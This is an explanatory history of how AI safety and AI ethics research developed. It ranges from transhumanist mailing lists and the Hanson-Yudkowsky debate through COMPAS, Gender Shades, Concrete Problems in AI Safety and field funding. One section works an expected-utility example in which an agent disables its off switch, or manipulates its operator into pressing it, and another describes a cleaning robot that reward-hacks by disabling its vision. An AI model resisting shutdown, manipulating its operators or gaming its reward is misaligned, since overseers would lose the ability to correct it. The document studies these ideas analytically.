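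Enthusiasm for technology explains why these people thought about superintelligence when most university researchers did not, but not why some of them came to fear it, since everything in the 1999 message favoured speed. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, suggest that the transhumanists looked so closely at the benefits of new technologies that they gradually noticed the harms. Someone who believed a machine could abolish ageing could easily start to wonder what else it could do.

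According to the memoir, the group's members concluded that they were too bad at reasoning to help avert the danger. Yudkowsky grew so frustrated with the writer's mistakes in probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 his essays on reasoning moved to a new forum, LessWrong. Its readers learned to put probabilities on their beliefs and to compare choices by their expected results. That training probably made them receptive to an argument about AI made in those terms, and less receptive to evidence like Forsythe's, which came from watching people at work.

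### The Californian Ideology and the machine nobody could stop building

The British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995) had described the wider setting in *The Californian Ideology* before Yudkowsky sent his message. They argued that writers, hackers, capitalists and artists on the American West Coast had combined the personal freedom of the hippies with free-market economics. Because these people believed computers would make everyone both free and rich, they saw no need to choose between the two kinds of politics. The essay mentions the Extropians only in passing, as a "cult" with philosophers that European artists and academics were eager to imitate.

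Barbrook and Cameron objected that the believers had forgotten that the government paid for much of their technology. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and the Internet depended almost completely on federal money for its first twenty years. The believers also ignored the racism, poverty and pollution around them. Their outlook could easily affect which remedies for a technological danger they took seriously, since people who think governments only get in the way are unlikely to start with regulation.

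In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some kinds of research because they were too dangerous. The Singularity Institute instead wanted to build a superintelligence safely. Beard and Torres connect this attitude with Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases. The conjecture leaves open whether research could cease, but Beard and Torres complain that people treated it as a reason to think dangerous technologies were inevitable.

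*The Californian Ideology* is a polemic, and Barbrook discussed its debt to Marx and Engels in an interview with Schneider (2023), *Polemic Becomes Canon*. It fits the optimism of the 1999 message well, but it gives no reason to expect that believers in technology would start warning in the next decade that technology might kill everyone.

### How the rational agent became a dangerous machine

The warning used a model from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered someone choosing between gambles and set out conditions for consistent preferences, now usually given as four:

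- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers A to B still prefers A when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

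They proved that a person who meets these conditions behaves as if every outcome *x* had a number *u(x)*, its utility. The person always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Anyone who breaks the conditions can lose money. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with and less money.

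The theorem does not specify what a person should want. A saint and a murderer can both have consistent preferences. Bostrom later made a similar point about machines in his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He meant it to answer people who assumed that a very intelligent machine would naturally become good.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would behave alike in some ways. Burden and colleagues list the "drives" he expected: to protect themselves, improve themselves, behave rationally, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. Nobody would need to program these in, because each helps with almost any goal.

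A small example shows how this works. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. It will certainly finish unless somebody switches it off first, and there is a 10% chance of that. Disabling the switch costs it 0.02 points. Its expected scores are:

- leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- disabling the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

So the agent disables the switch, and would do so whenever that meant losing less than 0.10 in value. It does not fear death or care about its own survival. In general, if the task is worth *V* and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the agent resists whenever resisting loses less than *p* × *V*. An operator who is more likely to use the switch therefore gives the agent more reason to disable it. The same calculation applies to resources. If a second computer would raise the agent's chance of finishing from 80% to 90%, the agent will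 take it whenever that means losing less than 0.10.

Giving the agent points for accepting a shutdown can keep it from tampering with the switch, but can also lead it to seek a shutdown. Suppose it gets 0.9 for being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, more than the 0.98 from tampering. But if the agent discovers that the task is hard and that it has only a 50% chance of finishing even if nobody interferes, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, while being switched off is worth 0.9. It then has a reason to alarm its operator into pressing the button.

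Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, and they found that property surprisingly hard to specify. Burden and colleagues report that Nate Soares of MIRI and others ran into difficulty whichever reward they chose for shutdown. The agent resists shutdown if the reward is too small and provokes it if the reward is too large. If designers make the agent exactly indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

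Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into a factory. Limiting the task does not necessarily prevent this kind of outcome. If the machine's owners ask for exactly one million paperclips, it can never rule out a miscount, so it may turn the Earth into equipment for recounting them. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, except that, by Omohundro's argument, the machine also has a reason to interfere with its off switch.

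The agent in the example has no purpose except finishing its task, and it disables the switch as a means to that end. Grba (2025) misses this argument in *Insidious Imaginaries* by objecting that software designed to pursue a fixed goal would not by itself adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

The argument is weaker where it moves from consistent preferences to dangerous ones. An agent whose strongest preference was to leave its operator in control could satisfy all four conditions. To conclude that a machine is dangerous, one must also assume that its goal leaves out the operator's wishes, and that it can foresee a shutdown and has the knowledge and means to prevent it. A spam filter meets almost none of these requirements. Burden and colleagues also point out that people do not obviously maximize any utility function, so an intelligent machine may not have to either. But many programs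 do learn by maximizing expected reward, so the model has some basis in how machines work.

Someone who thinks with this model will notice that a very competent system can still do terrible things, and that its makers may be unable to correct it. But they can easily overlook other failures. The model assumes a competent agent, which excludes errors like MYCIN's absurd prescription for the cholera patient. It also assumes a single goal, which leaves out the question of whose goal that should be and the danger of an obedient machine that helps its owner hurt somebody else. Discrimination like the hospital program's doesn't fit the model either, because that program made no plans and didn't try to avoid being switched off.

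The rational-agent model was chosen partly because nobody in 2008 could experiment on a superintelligence, but anyone could calculate what an ideal agent would do. The model was not specific to libertarians, since AI research in general was moving towards rational agents at the time. But university researchers also knew the mathematics, which had been available for sixty years, and the people who applied it to machines that resist their makers were mostly those who already expected such machines to arrive.

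### Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about one machine or many

Omohundro's argument covers what a machine would try to do, but not whether any machine would be strong enough to succeed against everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the second question on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in what the participant's memoir calls the "AI foom debate".

Hanson reasoned from economic history. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. He thought another jump of that size was possible, and that machines might cause it. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier jumps. Rivals copied inventions, bought them or hired the people who understood them. Hanson expected machine intelligence to need many separate tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, so even the leading project would have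 to trade with others.

Yudkowsky replied that economic history describes people whose brains stayed much the same, so it could not show what would happen once a mind could redesign itself. He argued that in an intelligence explosion like the one Good had described, a small team's program might become unstoppable before anyone could copy it. He also pointed to evolution, in which fairly modest changes to ape brains had produced a species that controls the fate of all the others.

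Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what evidence to rely on. Hanson trusted generalizations that had already proved useful in many past cases. Yudkowsky thought those cases lacked the cause that mattered, self-improvement, so he argued from how it would work. No experiment available in 2008 could have settled the disagreement.

The answer affects which failures are worth studying. If one system pulls far ahead of the world, the outcome depends on its goals, and its makers have to get them right the first time. If thousands of systems with different owners develop together, the important problems look more like those of wages, property, contracts and competition. Yudkowsky's expectation that one system would pull ahead had more influence on early research into AI's dangers. Hanson came from the same circle and appears in the memoir's account of the SL4 years. Belonging to that circle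 helps explain why both men took superhuman machines seriously, but Hanson's training as an economist better explains why he expected a market.

### Three waves of research on existential risk

Bostrom, who had trained in philosophy and computer science, brought these discussions into a university. In a 2002 paper, he defined an *existential risk* as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk studies from the 2002 paper and divide its history into three waves. They warn that the waves overlap and many researchers moved between them.

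In the first wave, what counted as a risk depended on hopes for a transhuman future. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds: "bangs", in which intelligent life suddenly goes extinct; "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman; "shrieks", in which people achieve only a narrow and undesirable kind of posthumanity; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilization slowly loses everything of value. Under this scheme, a peaceful world that never moved beyond ordinary human life would be an existential disaster, although many people would call it a success.

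Bostrom also drew on a form of utilitarianism that aims to maximize total well-being. He estimated that computers built across our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^38 simulated lives per century. Compared with such numbers, even wars and epidemics were "mere ripples". First-wave researchers tried to trace each disaster to a single preventable cause, and AI suited that method well. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that was told to solve a mathematical problem and turned the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who had asked.

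The second wave grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and later funded much of the field. Its members ranked problems by how important, neglected and tractable they were. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. This would include a world dictatorship that eventually collapsed, which they thought Bostrom's definition did not. A minority worried more about futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale.

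Beard and Torres write that many in this wave gave priority to controlling superintelligence without necessarily thinking it the most likely catastrophe. They did so because few people were working on it and they thought more work would help. Culture may have shaped that second judgement, although it seems to favour tractability over culture as an explanation. Nobody had controlled a superintelligence, so they had no record of success to judge by, and they were assessing whether the problem could be solved with probability and decision theory, which they already knew well.

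Third-wave researchers, many of whom came from fields such as disaster studies and public policy, paid more attention to how societies become vulnerable. A minor shock can ruin a fragile society, so researchers who look only for an enormous cause may miss how a catastrophe happens. In AI, this led them to consider risks from how increasingly powerful systems interact with society, including malicious use. They relied less on a shared ethical theory, and their definitions became less precise, as Beard and Torres concede.

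The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, whom Beard and Torres place in this wave, divided risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks, among which she includes AI, arrive suddenly, fit neatly into an academic discipline, and come from technology, which supports flattering ideas about human ingenuity. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion and mass unemployment, develop slowly and belong to no single discipline. Her distinction gives a cultural reason why the threat of a machine takeover attracted clever people. It does not show that they chose badly, because a sudden disaster leaves little time to learn from mistakes.

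### The dispute over "TESCREAL"

Émile Torres later wrote a much harsher account of the same history with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism resembles Extropianism, rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Their argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

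They first claim that profit does not fully explain the race to build AGI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money but calls the ideologies "no less integral". This is persuasive for the early years. When the Singularity Institute was founded, nobody was making money from AGI, and Yudkowsky had to look for millionaires. It is harder to say how much ideology adds once large companies expect enormous returns.

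Gebru and Torres then treat the seven movements as one bundle, with transhumanism at its center. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to determine the future and think human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Still, people can share some premises without accepting all seven doctrines; an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

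*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a statement from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the argument, which distinguishes two waves of eugenics and places the modern TESCREAL movements in the second.

Even if that history is right, an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. The off-switch calculation gives the same result whoever does it. The worry also has other sources, such as Wiener's bottle factory and Weld and Etzioni's softbots. Knowing an idea's origins can still help in finding unchecked assumptions. One candidate is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, so that one being can have vastly more of it than another.

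Finally, Gebru and Torres claim that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while their builders talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. They prefer well-scoped systems with defined purposes. These claims are about present-day people and products, so tracing the movement's intellectual history cannot prove them. The hospital program discriminated even though it was not an attempt to build a superintelligence. And a company might use talk of safety to avoid accountability even if the danger were real.

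Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it, while others will worry more about something like climate change. That is largely right when the probability is high, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today. When the probability is tiny, values matter much more. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives may act on a chance that someone concerned mainly with the present would ignore. Brennan replies that philosophers usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that few people organize their lives around a one-in-a-billion danger.

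### What 81 papers left out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, tested a narrower criticism, that arguments about existential risk from AI depend on unstated assumptions. They searched two large databases of academic publications in September 2024 and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

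Many of the papers compared machines with people as if the two were competing. A considerable number linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, often without evidence that a machine could have either. Others calculated probabilities. One estimated that language models could help reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make speculation look objective and make authors look like experts on the future.

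Most strikingly, they found that almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, data centres, institutions or politics that an out-of-control AI would depend on. In one of the few exceptions, the author compared such an AI to a corporate market already pursuing profit beyond anyone's control. One would expect this omission from people who reason about rational agents, since the off-switch example doesn't include who owns the agent or who pays for its electricity.

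The review tells us less about the mailing-list tradition itself, because it covered only indexed academic papers, and Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom made many of their best-known arguments in blogs and books. Its criticism of claims about consciousness does not apply to Omohundro's argument, which assumes that a machine can plan but not that it can feel. Bareis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. An argument that never mentions data centres is incomplete, but it fails for that reason only if a lack of data centres would actually stop the machine.

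## 2014 to 2022: fairness research and technical safety research become separate communities

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That December, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who studied how computers can discriminate, ran a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who shared Bostrom's worries.

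The two meetings helped start two research communities. *AI ethics research* studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. In those years, most people used *AI safety research* to mean work on systems that do harmful things their designers did not intend. The hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were fits both descriptions, so the subject matter alone did not require separate communities.

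### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica gave fairness researchers their best-known problem when it published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who faced none, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

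Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a program judges two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 300 will. In both groups, the program labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend.

- In group A it catches 300 reoffenders and labels 500 people high-risk, so 200 labels are wrong. That is 40% of the 500 people who would not have reoffended.
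- In group B it catches 180 reoffenders and labels 300 people high-risk, so 120 labels are wrong. That is 17% of the 700 people who would not have reoffended.

Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove correct and *c* the share of reoffenders the program catches. The false alarm rate is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* has a higher false alarm rate, so no program can equalize all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never errs. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar result.

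The dispute suited computer scientists, who could compare definitions of fairness, prove theorems about them and test programs on public data. The formulas left out some of what had made COMPAS controversial. New charges depend partly on where police patrol, and no definition of fairness settles whether judges should hold people in jail because of a prediction. Lawyers and social scientists pressed these questions, and from 2018 the field had two conferences of its own, FAccT and AIES. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no equivalent peer-reviewed conference for AI safety.

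### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She wrote her 2017 master's thesis on the problem, then did a larger study of it with Timnit Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research and later helped coin "TESCREAL".

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by examining the photographs that researchers used to test face recognition. The US government had released one collection, IJB-A, as the most geographically diverse available. About 80% of the people in it had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Another standard collection, made up of celebrity photographs, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face-recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, but its makers had not broken the result down by race or gender.

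So the two researchers built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The error rates were:

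| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its overall accuracy of about 94% without anyone suspecting a problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but between 61% and 72% of the errors.

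Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and photo quality could have caused the difference. The South African portraits were consistent, and both skin groups were well represented. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not disclosed.

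The study covered one task, used only two gender labels, and did not follow what happened to people whom the programs misjudged. Still, it is a good test of why people study some failures and not others. Difficulty explains little of the delay, because the method was to label photographs and count mistakes, which any of the three companies could have done. The problem was also partly known, since a 2012 study had found that face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. When the US standards agency, NIST, tested gender classifiers in 2015, it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini looked more closely after the software had failed on her, which supports the idea that who works in a field affects which failures get noticed.

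### A cleaning robot and five problems

AI safety researchers also needed problems that machine-learning researchers would recognize as theirs. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied five. The group worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and thought that talk of superintelligence often led to vague speculation. They wrote instead about *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a badly chosen objective, careless training or some other mistake in building a system. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot:

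- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: people cannot check everything the robot throws away, so it must learn from occasional checks to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- *Safe exploration*: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
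- *Distributional shift*: the robot brings habits it learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

A designer can subtract points if the robot breaks the vase, but cannot list everything else it might break. Penalizing any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that people make. The designer could instead penalize only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not safe when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

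Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings. *Empowerment*, an existing measure, captures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future state. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. A robot penalized for empowerment might even break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

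"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described failures that a graduate student could try to fix, and suggested experiments for each of its five problems. It recast Bostrom's paperclip machine as a reward function that researchers could use to train an agent in simulation, so they could work on the problem and publish results without believing in superintelligence. The off switch, central to Omohundro's argument, appeared only in a brief remark about side effects. Because the paper was about accidents, it also left out people who deliberately use a system to hurt others.

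Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and economics, but they treated these as different subjects. Their own categories of accidents could include fairness failures. One category was having the wrong objective, as the hospital program did when it predicted costs although its designers cared about illness. They also listed "insufficient or poorly curated training data" as a cause of accidents, and it is a likely cause of the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

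The paper's stated aim was to find problems ready for experiments, so tractability explains well which parts of Bostrom's worry it took up. But tractability does not explain why the group started from that worry, because discrimination was just as ready for experiments in 2016, as an analysis of COMPAS had shown a month earlier.

### What the most cited papers valued

Most machine-learning researchers belonged to neither community. Abeba Birhane did her doctorate among people focused on their models and data sets, and according to the Mozilla Foundation's *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, nobody around her was asking what the data contained. She and five colleagues set out to measure what researchers in the field cared about.

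In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues analyzed 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team coded more than 3,500 sentences for the values they expressed and rated how far each paper's justification rested on a technical or a social problem. Two people coded 40% of the papers, and their agreement on values had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

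Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that the study's first version found it in 87% of papers. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project connected to a social need, and 1% discussed any possible harm. The most cited papers also had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

The sample shows what the field cited most, which may differ from what its members cared about. Some of the papers were probably so abstract that a paragraph on harm would have been guesswork. In 2020, after the last papers in the sample, NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Still, 1% is very low for a period when the same methods were coming into use in hospitals and courts, and it helps explain why people who wanted to study harm, of either kind, built their own communities.

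### Stochastic Parrots and two departures

By 2020 Gebru was leading Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever-larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from more internet text than anyone could inspect, and produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for understanding. It also argued that the race to build larger models was drawing effort away from other research.

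Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company announced it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. That criticism may have been fair, and reviewers often ask for missing references. But FAccT accepted the paper, and Google was investing heavily in the technology it examined. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules.

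Also in December 2020, Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI. In 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic to build advanced models with more attention to safety. In December 2021 Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, with $3.7 million from foundations, to work independently of technology companies. Amodei's and Gebru's departures drew the two communities further apart. Many safety researchers thought they could do the most good inside the companies that built the largest models, while many ethics researchers had just seen a critic lose her job at one of them.

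Safety researchers in companies faced pressure too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the safety community as an epistemic culture, in Knorr Cetina's sense, to understand how it kept its priorities as it grew. They claimed that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge had fused, according to the announcement of Ahmed's talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. They examined four places where this happened.

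A typical member first encounters the community through web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. The best-known source of advice is 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* introduced the charity's guide to existential risk from AI, the longest and most detailed guide to a problem it had published. Such advice can give someone who wants to do good a threat model, a reading list and a job to apply for. One adviser at the charity, Kasewa, reports speaking to about 1,400 people.

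Forecasting produced estimates of the danger from advanced AI that outsiders could cite. In one survey of 2,704 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Few of these researchers could have belonged to the safety community, so people outside it also believed in the danger. However, the people who asked the question already thought it was important.

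Research papers often circulated on forums before peer review. According to Transformer, people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum need the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. They can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong.

Prizes let funders choose which questions people work on. One competition in 2022 offered $20,000 for short, persuasive arguments that AI safety matters, which rewarded people for spreading a view the organizers already held. But the same year, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, which suggests the community wanted more than agreement. The fund closed before it chose any winners.

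The study explains how a set of priorities could survive as thousands of new people joined. It does not show that the priorities were wrong, and it did not examine AI ethics researchers in the same depth, though they also have their own conferences, reading lists and shared suspicions. The study appeared in an issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that the ideology of a few industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. A sociologist following Bloor's rule should also ask how that view spreads.

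### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, dominated early funding for AI safety. Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. A $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of the 2017 figure. In 2019, Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to a new policy centre at Georgetown University.

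The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, was briefly a second large source of funding. It gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants.

A July 2026 compilation of the field's history lists 323 events since 2005, including 79 grants worth about $764 million. Philosophy and strategy account for 67% of its events up to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 on, when technical work makes up about 60%. However, the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly, and the 67% comes from only nine events. The shift towards experiments is real, but these percentages are not a reliable measure of its size.

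The grant figures are a better guide, although some are announced budgets rather than payments. They show governments becoming major funders from 2023, when Britain committed £100 million to what became its AI safety institute. Canada, Australia and others followed. Private funding continued. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety and security tools. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, announced $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

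Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The publication Transformer reports that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Donors probably had more influence over who could enter the field and stay in it than over which technical problem each person chose. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, became one of the field's most popular subjects even though the compilation lists only about $1 million in grants for it. Companies such as Anthropic paid for much of this work themselves, so it does not appear in grant records.

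### How much safety researchers agree

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 members of the safety community between March 2023 and February 2024. They did not all believe in the same disaster, although critics often describe the community as if everyone in it did. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree with it, because McLean did not raise every subject with every person.

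Alex Turner argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people meant, whereas older arguments had imagined AI taking instructions too literally. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. This could happen without superintelligence, in a way similar to a bank run.

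Nine of them complained that their own field relied too much on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Eight called the field too insular, and two of them said it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

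McLean sought out people with different opinions, so the interviews cannot show how common any view is. Nobody from MIRI took part, which left out the most likely defenders of the older arguments. Everyone he asked at least partly accepted that AI could be an existential risk. The interviews therefore refute the claim that safety researchers agree on how disaster would happen, but they cannot show whether researchers who doubt the risk altogether feel welcome.

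The argument about insularity continued in 2025 and 2026. Transformer, which receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, described a field whose members often share funders, offices, homes and partners. It cited researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI with ape-language research from fifty years earlier, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. A later Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, argued that a technical community focused on extinction had cut itself off from the wider public.

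Safety researchers answer that speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many machine-learning researchers outside the safety community skip journals for the same reason. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, collected weaker excuses, including that people did not know how to write machine-learning papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

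Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded all ten, and the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%. New papers also rarely have replications to cite, and the pilot did not include other machine-learning papers for comparison. The pilot shows that outside checking is uncommon in alignment research, but not that insularity is the reason.

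### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

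Their objection became known as the distraction argument. They argued that warnings of extinction are so dramatic that they take a large share of limited public attention, money and legislators' time, leaving less for people whom AI is already harming. They also argued that companies benefit, because a focus on future catastrophe does not require them to change their present products. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly describe the conflict as a struggle over attention, funding and preparedness.

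The claim about public attention is the easiest to test. In three survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms concerned them more than catastrophe in every case. This is good evidence that people do not simply trade one worry for the other. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which may have time for only one bill.

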